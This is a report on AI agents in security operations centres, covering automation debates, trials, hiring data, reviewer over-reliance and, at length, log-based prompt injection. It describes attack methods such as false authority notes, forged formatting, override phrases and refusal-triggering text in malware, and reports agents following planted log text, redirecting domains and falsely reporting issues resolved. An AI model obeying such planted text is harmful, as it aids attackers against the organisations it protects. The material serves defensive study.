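In October 2026 Nick Schneider, the chief executive of Arctic Wolf, said his company had worked out the bare minimum needed to run a SOC and concluded that agents could perform about 75% of the roles almost entirely (Alspach, 2026, *75 Percent Of SOC Roles Could Become ‘Almost Entirely Agentic’*). People would still make the key decisions, provide oversight and deal with customers.

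The best argument for automation is that there are too many alerts for people to read and attackers move too fast. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, and the security chiefs among them considered automation essential. One chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already given a language model part of the response to impossible-travel alerts. An analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

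Arctic Wolf sells an agentic SOC, and Schneider gave no breakdown of the roles behind his figure. Also, 75% of the roles may not account for 75% of the staff, since a SOC with eight kinds of role could automate six and still employ most of its people in the other two. Schneider expects customers to differ in how much they trust agents, and Arctic Wolf is building a way for them to choose which decisions need a person.

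### The case for assistance

The opposing view is that agents should gather the evidence and people should decide what it means. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred this arrangement. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. The model had no information showing that the company had scheduled them.

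Someone also has to take responsibility for an agent's mistakes. A security chief in the same study asked how a customer would react to hearing that ransomware had encrypted its files because a language model made a mistake. Agents that investigate alerts nobody used to open aren't taking over anyone's work. EY expects tier 1 analysts to move up into tier 2 work, switching between triage and deeper investigation with help from AI.

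These arguments aren't equally good reasons to expect analysts to keep their jobs. A company can write down its backup schedule and give it to the agent. Responsibility is harder to hand over, but one person can be responsible for many agents. The point about unopened alerts is convincing for now, but once agents investigate every alert, any further improvement will reduce the work left for people.

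### Analysts working with AI

Two randomised trials have compared analysts working with and without an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, used Dropzone's product in one, and Microsoft tested its own in the other, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Other researchers observed working SOCs. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Copilot with similar ones that hadn't. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) logged the questions that analysts at the managed security provider eSentire put to GPT-4. In the newest study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe how they built an agent inside a university's SOC.

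| Study | Sample | Main result | Funder or commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people, two simulated alerts | 45% and 61% faster, and more accurate | Supported by Dropzone, which sells the agent |
| *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | Microsoft, which sells the agent |
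| Bono and colleagues | 177 organisations, 95,522 incidents | 30% less time per incident in the third month | Microsoft, which sells Copilot |
| Singh and colleagues | 45 analysts, 3,090 questions over ten months | 31% of questions were about commands | CSIRO, Australia's science agency, with eSentire |
| Banstola and colleagues | 6 analysts, 108 real tickets | An estimated 30–50% less time per ticket | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research |

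The Alliance's trial has a strong design, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the better analysts all ended up with the agent. But accounts of its results differ. The press release says that analysts with AI were 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives scores of 97% with AI against 68% without it on the first alert, and 85% against 63% on the second. Those gaps are 29 and 22 percentage points, the reverse of the press release's order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the analysts without AI 86% and 81%, which would shrink the second gap to four points, a difference that could easily be chance with 148 people.

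If the Alliance's own scores are right, they also support replacement, since analysts working by hand reached the wrong conclusion about a third of the time without realising it. Analysts in both groups, with and without AI, rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of four. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the AI didn't make people overconfident, but it also means that an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to whether the analyst is right.

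The Alliance also reports that thoroughness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group, and attributes the declines to fatigue. However, the second alert may have been harder to write up, and handling two alerts is very different from working a night shift.

Microsoft's phishing trial tested two kinds of help from an agent: ordering the queue of emails and giving verdicts on them. One group of analysts saw emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Another saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked through a random queue. Analysts with the agent's help improved their verdict accuracy by 77% over the control group. However, the emails came from a pool with only 11 malicious ones, so the results may depend on how hard those were to judge.

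Bono and colleagues studied an assistant, Copilot, in 2024, before agents became common. The 30% saving appeared only in the third month after adoption, and its margin of error runs from almost no saving to about 50%. They warn that an organisation might adopt Copilot just as its SOC gets a bigger budget and more staff, which would also speed up the work. They measured how fast analysts closed incidents but not whether the analysts were right, so quickly dismissing a real attack would count as a success.

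At eSentire, analysts mostly asked GPT-4 to explain commands, improve their writing or interpret code. Only 4% of requests sought a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. These requests are weak evidence for CSIRO's conclusion that language models are valuable for supporting analysts' decisions rather than replacing analysts. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy stopped analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it whether an alert was a real attack. Use was also very uneven, and one analyst sent about 600 of the questions.

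The university study is smaller but more relevant, because its agent investigated real alerts. The agent could search logs and draft a report but couldn't change anything. Analysts reused at least some of its text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67%. The agent was often too cautious. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a kind of web tunnel, which looks suspicious in the logs but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. That knowledge is a good example of the context people contribute, though someone could give it to the agent in a sentence.

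The time saved is less certain. Of the two analysts who used the agent most, one took a median of 9.9 minutes per ticket, compared with a pre-trial estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The other took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. A third analyst took 20.6 minutes, longer than their estimate of eight minutes for a routine ticket but within their range for a complex one. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, so they may have picked ones it handled well.

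### Jobs cut and jobs never advertised

If agents were already replacing security staff on a large scale, employers would probably be advertising fewer jobs. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* uses data from the job site Indeed to compare the six months to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier:

| Cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7 | Share of all advertisements | Growth over a year |
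|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.5% |
| With a senior title | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| With a junior title | 0.7% | 5.9% |

Advertisements for juniors grew, after falling by 0.6% in the previous half-year's comparison, but more slowly than the total. Advertisements for senior staff rose sharply. The figures fit a shift towards experienced staff better than a collapse in junior hiring, but they are weak evidence about tier 1 analysts, because more than nine in ten advertisements had neither a junior nor a senior title and the growth figures cover all of cybersecurity. SOC analyst was still the third most common role, with 12% of advertisements.

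Employers are also asking for different skills. The share of job advertisements that required AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. In Cisco's survey of 8,000 security leaders, 49% said that experience with AI agents was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates, and 48% said the same of technical depth. Cisco sells security products and runs training programmes, so it has an interest in saying that workers need new skills.

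Job advertisements don't show layoffs. There seems to be no reliable count of SOC analysts who have lost their jobs to AI, and companies' own explanations would be a weak basis for one, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

Jobs that nobody advertises are even harder to count. Huntress's customer numbers grew by nearly a quarter between March and November 2026. If it had kept its SOC at 50 people, it would have avoided hiring about 12 more without dismissing anyone. A SOC with high staff turnover could also shrink without dismissals by not replacing people who leave. But some of the missing jobs might not have existed even without agents, because a service that needed more analysts would cost more and attract fewer customers.

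The evidence up to early 2026 doesn't show that agents have cut the number of security jobs. It is consistent with agents having slowed growth in tier 1 jobs, and it doesn't cover agents released since then.

### When reviewers stop checking

An analyst who approves an agent's verdicts all day has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, an analyst who spent each shift rechecking alerts that Direct-Prompt had closed, at 24 alerts per shift, would find a missed attack about once every 100 shifts, so the checking would usually seem like a waste of time.

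Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to rate five risks of language models, and over-reliance came out highest, ahead of invented facts. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that people find that the tool works, skip a review because it's easier, and then skip it again, until "the LLM makes more and more decisions, and we are not even noticing".

The interviewees blamed time pressure and exhaustion, among other things. They also thought people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. Many wanted models to explain their reasoning so that analysts could check it, but one engineer pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

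Research in other fields supports the engineer's worry. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, although they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. It also distinguishes between following bad advice and missing a problem that the tool didn't flag. The second is more dangerous in a SOC because the missed problem may be an attack.

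The university's analysts didn't trust the agent's reports until they could check them easily, and they hardly used the agent in its first four weeks. Use began to rise after Banstola and colleagues had the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up, and it reached 48% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm what a search returned, but it doesn't show them which searches the agent should have run and didn't.

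Banstola and colleagues consider their results reassuring about over-reliance. Analysts read the reports, changed verdicts and caught some errors, including a web address that the agent had made up. But they almost always corrected the agent in the same direction. They deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one. The study's figures also imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But the figures would look the same if analysts had scrutinised the agent's alarms and accepted its dismissals without checking, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets.

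Microsoft's phishing trial has a similar gap. Its analysts didn't tend to accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious without checking it, which suggests they could catch false alarms. In the product itself, however, the agent closes emails it judges harmless so that analysts don't have to read them. If the agent misses an attack, an analyst may never review it.

### How new analysts learn to judge an agent

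Checking an agent's work takes skill, which analysts have traditionally learned by doing the tasks that agents now take over. As Cisco puts it, "The layer AI automates first is the layer where judgment was learned." Some of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought models were most useful to junior staff. If both are right, junior analysts gain the most from an agent but can't reliably tell when it's wrong.

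The university's SOC avoided this problem by giving the agent only to experienced analysts, who had worked there for at least six months and had learned to triage by hand. But its student analysts stay only one to two years, so if the SOC gave everyone the agent, it could soon have no students who had learned without it. One analyst was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

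Chaudhary and Jagadeesh of Google call this the "apprentice gap". They propose that new staff triage alerts without AI during training, so that they don't get used to rubber-stamping. They also want SOCs to keep permanent practice labs, where staff solve security puzzles to maintain their skills. Cisco recommends that juniors do basic tasks by hand on dedicated rotations, and compares this to airline pilots rehearsing engine failures in simulators.

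The proposal is sensible, but Chaudhary and Jagadeesh offer no evidence that it works. It also conflicts with their promise in the same article that new analysts can skip the usual six months of getting up to speed by relying on the agent's summaries. A SOC can't fully benefit from both. Manual training takes time, and a manager who bought agents to save time will be tempted to shorten it.

Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed on whether people learn when AI helps them. Cisco cites a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing with AI put in less effort and still did better in later tests without AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot but had learned very little. Triage may resemble either case, depending on whether junior analysts study the agent's reasoning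 or just accept it.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Singh and colleagues note that this kind of measure can also make people trust the AI too little. Having analysts decide first on every alert would remove most of the time the AI saves, but a SOC could do it for a small share of alerts and compare the analyst's verdict with the AI's. This would give junior analysts regular practice and show whether experienced staff were losing their skills.

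A SOC could also test its reviewers by mixing a few deliberately wrong dismissals into the alerts they review and counting how many they catch. Microsoft's researchers created such cases for the phishing trial by taking malicious emails, changing the agent's verdict to harmless and attaching a plausible justification. Comparing new staff who had triaged by hand with others who hadn't would test Google's proposal.

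## How can an attacker's text mislead an agent that reads logs?

An attacker who expects an agent to read the logs can try to cause a particular mistake by planting text where the logs will record it. This is *log-based injection*, a form of indirect prompt injection in which the instructions arrive in log or alert fields. In tests, such text has made language models miss attacks and report the wrong source. Attackers have also started putting text aimed at AI analysts into real malware, though there is little evidence that it has helped them.

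### Why SOCs are so exposed

Logs record the actions of attackers as well as legitimate users. An attacker without an account can still choose some of the recorded text, including web addresses, browser descriptions and the username typed into a login page. The service records that username even if no such user exists.

An attacker's text can reach an agent even when the attack is blocked, because security tools log what they block. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes laboratory demonstrations, shown at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, in which an attacker's text led agents to take unauthorised actions. In one, the text came from a web request that the defences had blocked and logged.

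In a SOC, an attack can deliver instructions to the agent directly, whereas instructions hidden on a web page reach a model only if a user later shows it the page. As Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a single web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. An alert is normally a setback for an intruder, but here it makes an agent more likely to read the text.

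Some log fields, such as the time and the visitor's IP address, are safer because the server writes them itself and an attacker can't fit a sentence into them. But a SOC that showed the model only fields like these would lose evidence such as the database command in an SQL injection attack, which is often in the requested URL.

### 48 tests on one model

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well log-based injection works against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested 48 conditions, combining four kinds of injected text, three tasks and four levels of defence. Each condition had 200 computer-generated log entries, 120 of them malicious. They added text to one field of each malicious entry, chosen at random from the fields an attacker could control.

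The attacker in this scenario has no login and doesn't know the model's instructions, only that a SOC probably uses a language model somewhere. The model has no tools, so the attacker's text can affect only the model's written output. An attack on classification succeeds if the model labels a malicious entry benign, and an attack on a recommendation succeeds if the model advises doing nothing or discourages escalation. An attack on a summary can succeed by making the model leave out the malicious activity or falsely conclude that it was benign.

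With no defence, the injection success rates were:

| Injected text | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude command to disregard earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier didn't label any of the 120 malicious entries containing the crude commands as benign, with or without a defence. Its much worse results with other kinds of text therefore aren't due to a general inability to spot these attacks.

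Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from older published results on prompt injection. It predicted the opposite, that crude commands would succeed 92% of the time against the undefended classifier. A SOC that tested its agent only with the best-known commands could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

False claims of authority worked much better. Text posing as a message from the SOC's own staff hid 82 of the 120 attacks from the undefended classifier. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight. This is plausible, because whether an alert is harmless often depends on facts missing from the log, such as whether someone approved the activity, and an attacker can invent that approval.

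At that rate, an attacker would have a 68% chance of hiding one alert and a 2% chance of hiding ten, if the model judged each alert independently. The true chance of hiding all ten is probably higher, as it is with an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Why summaries are easier to corrupt

One attack imitated the marker that ends a log entry, then added a forged conclusion. Without defences, it fooled the classifier 17% of the time but corrupted 96% of summaries. In that setup, the program joined all the fields into one run of text, so nothing reliably marked where the attacker's words ended.

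A classifier makes one narrow decision, and a plain sign of an attack may be enough to settle it. A model writing a summary also has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Injected text can succeed by influencing any of these choices. For example, it could cause the model to leave the attack out of the summary, even if the model would not have labelled the attack harmless.

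Pandey and Bhujang report that the summaries corrupted by imitated formatting omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. By their count, none explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitoring tool that looked only for false "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. However, the one corrupted summary that the paper quotes does call its entry benign, so the scoring may not be entirely consistent.

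Without a defence, attacks on summaries succeeded 38% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of text, compared with 21% for each of the other two tasks. False authority was an exception, as it succeeded more often against the classifier than against summaries.

This is worrying because an analyst who reads in a summary that nothing happened has little reason to open the log. Summarising was among the first jobs that SOCs gave AI assistants, and it looks like one of the safest because an assistant that only summarises can't close an alert or disable an account.

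A bad summary can also mislead the model that reads it. In the pipeline that Eilertsen and colleagues built, one call to the model summarises the search results and a later call gives a verdict. If injected text made the summary leave out the attack, the later call could reach the wrong verdict without following any injected instruction itself.

### What simple defences changed

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. All three put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. One did only this, one also filtered out suspicious phrases, and one also limited the model's output to fixed answers, such as a label or a prewritten sentence.

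The table shows the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best in each case, along with the average over all tasks and all four kinds of text:

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Tags and a warning | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Tags, a warning and a filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Tags, a warning and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

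Averaged across all four kinds of injection, fixed answers were the strongest defence, cutting the success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes text disguised as encoding, which failed in all 12 combinations of task and defence, and crude commands, which rarely worked. An attacker would do better to use one of the other two kinds. Against those, fixed answers and the filter were about equally good, cutting the average success rate from about 51% to 24% and 23% respectively.

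Crude commands corrupted more summaries with the filter in place (15%) than without any defence (7%). The difference could be chance, since the margin of error is several percentage points, or the filter may have removed some of the evidence along with the command.

Fixed answers seem to have made the classifier easier to fool with false authority. Attacks of this kind succeeded 15% of the time with only the tags and warning but 33% when the answers were fixed as well, a difference too large to put down to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two labels led the model to choose "benign" more often. However, they describe the defence as having three labels, including "suspicious", so the cause isn't clear.

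Each condition also included 80 harmless log entries, to catch any defence that worked by labelling everything malicious. The results tables don't show how the model labelled these entries. A SOC choosing between these defences would want to know, because a defence that escalated most harmless alerts would take up a lot of analysts' time.

### Other models and longer logs

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was the least accurate of the four models in the SIABench results, so a current frontier model might resist the same text much better. Pandey and Bhujang call their results a snapshot of one model and note that real logs contain cut-off fields and formatting quirks that could help or hurt an attacker.

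Pandey and Bhujang's model also couldn't look anything up. An agent that can search might find that nobody approved the activity, or find the intruder's next step. But each search can bring in more text from the attacker, and they expect agents with tools to be more exposed overall.

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima tested four other models as forensic agents that used a tool to examine a compromised Windows computer. He planted text in the computer's records to make the agent report that it had found no threat. When the analyst's request was brief and informal, the attack's success rate reached 100% with Qwen3-235B but never exceeded 34% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the request gave detailed steps and an exact answer format, the rate was 12% with one model and zero with the other three.

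That pattern fits the difference between summaries and labels, but in his strictest request Nakajima also told the agent what signs of an attack to look for, which may have helped as much as the format. His attacker has already broken into the computer and is therefore in a stronger position than a stranger sending web requests.

The amount of log text may matter too. *The blind sentinel*, from Emerging Evaluations Project, found that the attack worked best on short logs. When the log had ten lines, two small open models followed planted instructions almost every time, Qwen 2.5 7B in 100% of cases and Mistral 7B in 98%. Having long logs would give a SOC little protection, because an agent investigating one alert usually narrows its searches to a few relevant entries.

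### Demonstrations outside the benchmark

Tenable, a security company, found that log-based injection worked in Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant that Google's cloud customers were already using. Among other things, the assistant explains log entries. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could send a web request with instructions in the browser description. When a customer asked the assistant about the resulting log entry, the instructions reached Gemini as part of the prompt.

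A customer could trigger the attack without choosing the poisoned entry, by asking any question that made Gemini look for logs, such as what had run most recently. Gemini's answer could then include a convincing phishing link, and the customer would see the injected text only by opening the additional details. Tenable also warned that an attacker might be able to misuse other services connected to Gemini.

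Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid Tenable a bounty in February, and said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. The fix stops Gemini's log summaries from displaying clickable links. This makes phishing harder, but it wouldn't stop injected text from making a summary leave out an attack.

A researcher at SpiderLabs, part of the managed security provider LevelBlue, tried a similar idea on what he calls "one sunny British afternoon". LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three scenarios, each with a different model that the company doesn't name:

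| Log | Fields containing the text | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Browser description or requested address | Gave a false source IP address |
| Remote login service | Username | Gave a false source IP address |
| Windows failed logins | Username and domain | Blamed a computer in the payroll department |

All three attacks changed the facts in the summary without hiding that something had happened. In the Windows scenario, the model then recommended reviewing the false IP address for malicious activity. An analyst who followed this advice could waste time on the payroll computer while the intruder continued elsewhere. The summaries also left out the planted instructions, so an analyst would have to open the original log to find the deception.

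The researcher built these prototypes himself, giving them a short instruction to summarise logs and no warning that the logs might be hostile. They are closest to Pandey and Bhujang's undefended condition. LevelBlue shows successful examples but gives no success rates, so the attacks might have failed on other attempts. It also sells SIEM monitoring, so it has an interest in publicising such risks.

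LevelBlue withheld the third scenario while it dealt with the vendor, which *Scenario 3* later named as Microsoft. The issue was in Windows logging, not in a Microsoft AI product. Microsoft's documentation limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows recorded much longer ones from failed logins, leaving plenty of room for instructions. Microsoft decided that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

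That decision is understandable if you consider only the log, because a log should record even a strange username accurately. The damage happens when a model reads the name as an instruction. Shortening the field would make this attack harder, but attackers could use other fields, and investigators would lose part of what the intruder typed.

### Which fields survive the journey

Injected text has to get through several programs before an agent reads it. A SIEM may shorten long fields, rename them or split one entry into several parts, and an agent may receive only some of the result. Text that misleads a chatbot when a researcher pastes in a log entry could therefore reach an agent incomplete or not at all.

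Seymour, of the software company Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive in a SIEM that a large company uses. He then tested whether text in each field reached the agents that read from the SIEM and changed what they did. He presented the work in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at DEF CON in August 2026.

The poster's abstract describes four possible effects on an agent: it misses an attack, investigates a decoy, can't finish its analysis or uses its tools for the attacker. The abstract separates realistic effects from theoretical ones but gives no success rates and names no fields. It establishes that some attacker-controlled fields survive in a production system, which Pandey and Bhujang's synthetic logs couldn't show. Other companies would have to check their own systems, because a field that one SIEM drops might pass unchanged through another.

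### Text for AI analysts in real malware

Criminals and spies have started addressing AI analysts directly, mostly in malicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an article from Cisco's Talos group, examines 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment that describes the program as harmless and discourages AI tools from analysing it. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so its only purpose is to influence whoever reads the code.

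Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors, so other attackers evidently thought the idea was worth copying. But copying it took almost no effort, so its spread is little evidence that it worked.

In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a crude, apparently unfinished piece of malware called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained an early example of a message meant to make a model report that a file was clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) found that, in tests, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the message and continued their analysis.

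Phishing emails can also carry text aimed at AI tools. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* (2025) describes an August 2025 email that used a warning about an expiring password to deceive recipients and hidden text to confuse automated analysis.

By 2026, several attackers were trying to stop AI tools from finishing their analysis, which may be easier than getting them to classify malware as safe. The Hades campaign put malicious code into software packages that programmers download. The attackers added text about nuclear and biological weapons to the top of some files, apparently hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to read further. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a similar trick by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, in a script used against a target in Ukraine.

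Another malicious package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the harmful code. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attack in Mac malware that it links with high confidence to North Korean activity. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as full disks and expired credentials, formatted to look like part of the analysis tool. They seem designed to make an agent stop its analysis by suggesting that its session is failing.

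### Did any of it work?

According to Fetterman, the best techniques in the Talos samples steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter published the same day, gives 35% as the rate for the techniques in general. This makes them sound more reliable than they were, since the others must have done worse than the best ones.

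The Hades text made Anthropic's Claude stop its analysis when researchers tested it, according to Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), which cites Tom's Hardware. That shows the trick can interrupt a model, but not that Hades got past a company's defences this way. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports don't name any model or product that GuardBreaker fooled.

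Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on what the SOC does next. If the software sends every unfinished analysis to a person, the planted text may draw attention to the malware. If it treats the lack of a warning as a clean result, the attacker benefits as much as from a false verdict. Ordinary detection methods can also catch a file that a model won't read. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), searches for known code patterns and suspicious behaviour still work on Hades, and the trick mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model first.

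These attackers put their text in files and emails, so the samples aren't evidence that anyone has used log-based injection in a real attack. But Windows can log the text of a PowerShell script, including its comments, so a comment like FRUITSHELL's could reach an agent that never opens the file. Nakajima cites an earlier demonstration by the security company Sygnia in which comments in PowerShell commands manipulated an AI summary meant for a SOC.

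The known samples may also misrepresent how well such text works. Researchers find samples by searching for language obviously addressed to an AI, so they are more likely to miss subtler text, such as a false note that someone approved the activity. If an agent believed such a note and closed the alert, the SOC might never discover the attack, because the note would still be in the log but analysts might have no reason to look for it.

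## What changes when more agents are deployed and allowed to act?

Planted text can make a model mislabel an alert or leave an attack out of a summary. How much damage this does depends on how the SOC uses the model, and that is changing. Agents are gaining authority to act, each one connects to more systems, and people review less of their work. As more SOCs use agents, attackers also have more to gain from planting text for agents to read.

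### From bad advice to bad actions

When planted text misleads an agent that acts alone, the agent can disable an account or change a firewall rule before anyone reads its reasoning, whereas an analyst who gets bad advice from a misled AI assistant may still notice that something is wrong.

An agent's permissions limit the damage that injected instructions can do. An agent that can only isolate machines and suspend accounts could cause an outage, while one that can also edit firewall rules or reopen accounts could let the attacker in.

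*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how often debugging agents carry out commands planted in cloud logs. These agents look for the cause of a software fault and can run commands to repair it. In April 2026, Shah ran each of eight models five times on each of 32 logs containing planted commands, or 160 trials per model. The instructions allowed the agents to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. Shah also ran each model 50 times on harmless logs.

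| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
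| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but the planted text still seems to have affected it. It ran a dangerous command of its own in 31 of the 160 trials, and never did so on harmless logs. Llama ran dangerous commands on nearly half of the harmless logs, so it would be unsafe to give it these tools even if nobody attacked it. The last two columns are less reliable than the first because Shah identified dangerous commands using simple, unvalidated text patterns.

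Shah also told the agents to report their findings without carrying out any fixes, though they still had the tools. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 2%. The instruction alone removed most of the risk for most models.

The result is relevant to SOC agents because they also read logs that contain outsiders' text, and some of them can act on what they read. Shah's attacker only needs a way to cause an error that the software records. But debugging agents are probably easier to mislead, because they look for repair advice in error reports. Shah's agents could also run any command, while a SOC product may offer only a few fixed actions, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current SOC product would fail, but they show how much the choice of model can matter.

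A SOC agent can also choose the wrong action without any planted instructions. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) staged three kinds of attack against a system whose agent could propose responses such as blocking an address or disabling an account. The agent proposed 41 actions. For a password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. When the attacker used a valid account, it proposed blocking the address four times but never disabling the account, which would have left the intruder with a working password. In the third attack, it correctly decided to stop a malicious program but named the wrong target.

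All 41 actions needed a person's approval, and the researchers carried out none of them. Koutidis and colleagues work mostly at Clone Systems, a security company. They used a small model that runs on a single computer, and a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes.

### One agent, many systems

An agent that connects to several systems may read an attacker's text in one and have permission to make changes in another. Tenet, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, used this combination in the Ghostjacking demonstrations it presented at DEF CON in August 2026. The demonstrations involved Cloudflare, which filters and routes web traffic; Datadog, which monitors software; and Sentry, which collects error reports.

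SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes cases involving Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare case, a user asked an agent to review a web request that the firewall had blocked. The agent followed text planted in the request, redirected the company's domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. In the Datadog case, an agent ran the attacker's code, which stole cloud credentials. In the Sentry case, the platform's own agent presented a planted "fix" as its own finding, and a second agent relied on that finding and ran the attacker's code.

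The Cloudflare attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never ran a planted command in Shah's 160 trials. Ten attempts are a small sample, and Tenet profits if companies worry about this kind of attack. But even one success would show that Shah's 0% doesn't carry over to every setup.

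The results may differ partly because Shah wrote the planted text in advance, while Tenet could adapt its text to the target. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent write an attack on another. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adjusting them.

The demonstrations used coding agents with broad permissions, in configurations that Tenet chose. But reviewing blocked requests is ordinary SOC work, and a SOC agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake.

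It's unclear how many organisations are exposed. According to SC Media, Tenet found at least 48 with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures show only that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company can use either without giving an agent the permissions the attack needs.

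An attack can also reach more companies when one vendor's agent serves many customers. Suppose an attacker's text has a 1% chance of fooling the agent at each of 1,000 companies. If the companies use unrelated agents, the text will probably fool about ten of them. If they all use the same agent with the same instructions, the average is still ten, but the text may fool nearly all of them or none. The attacker could also become a customer and practise on the agent without setting off alerts at the intended victim.

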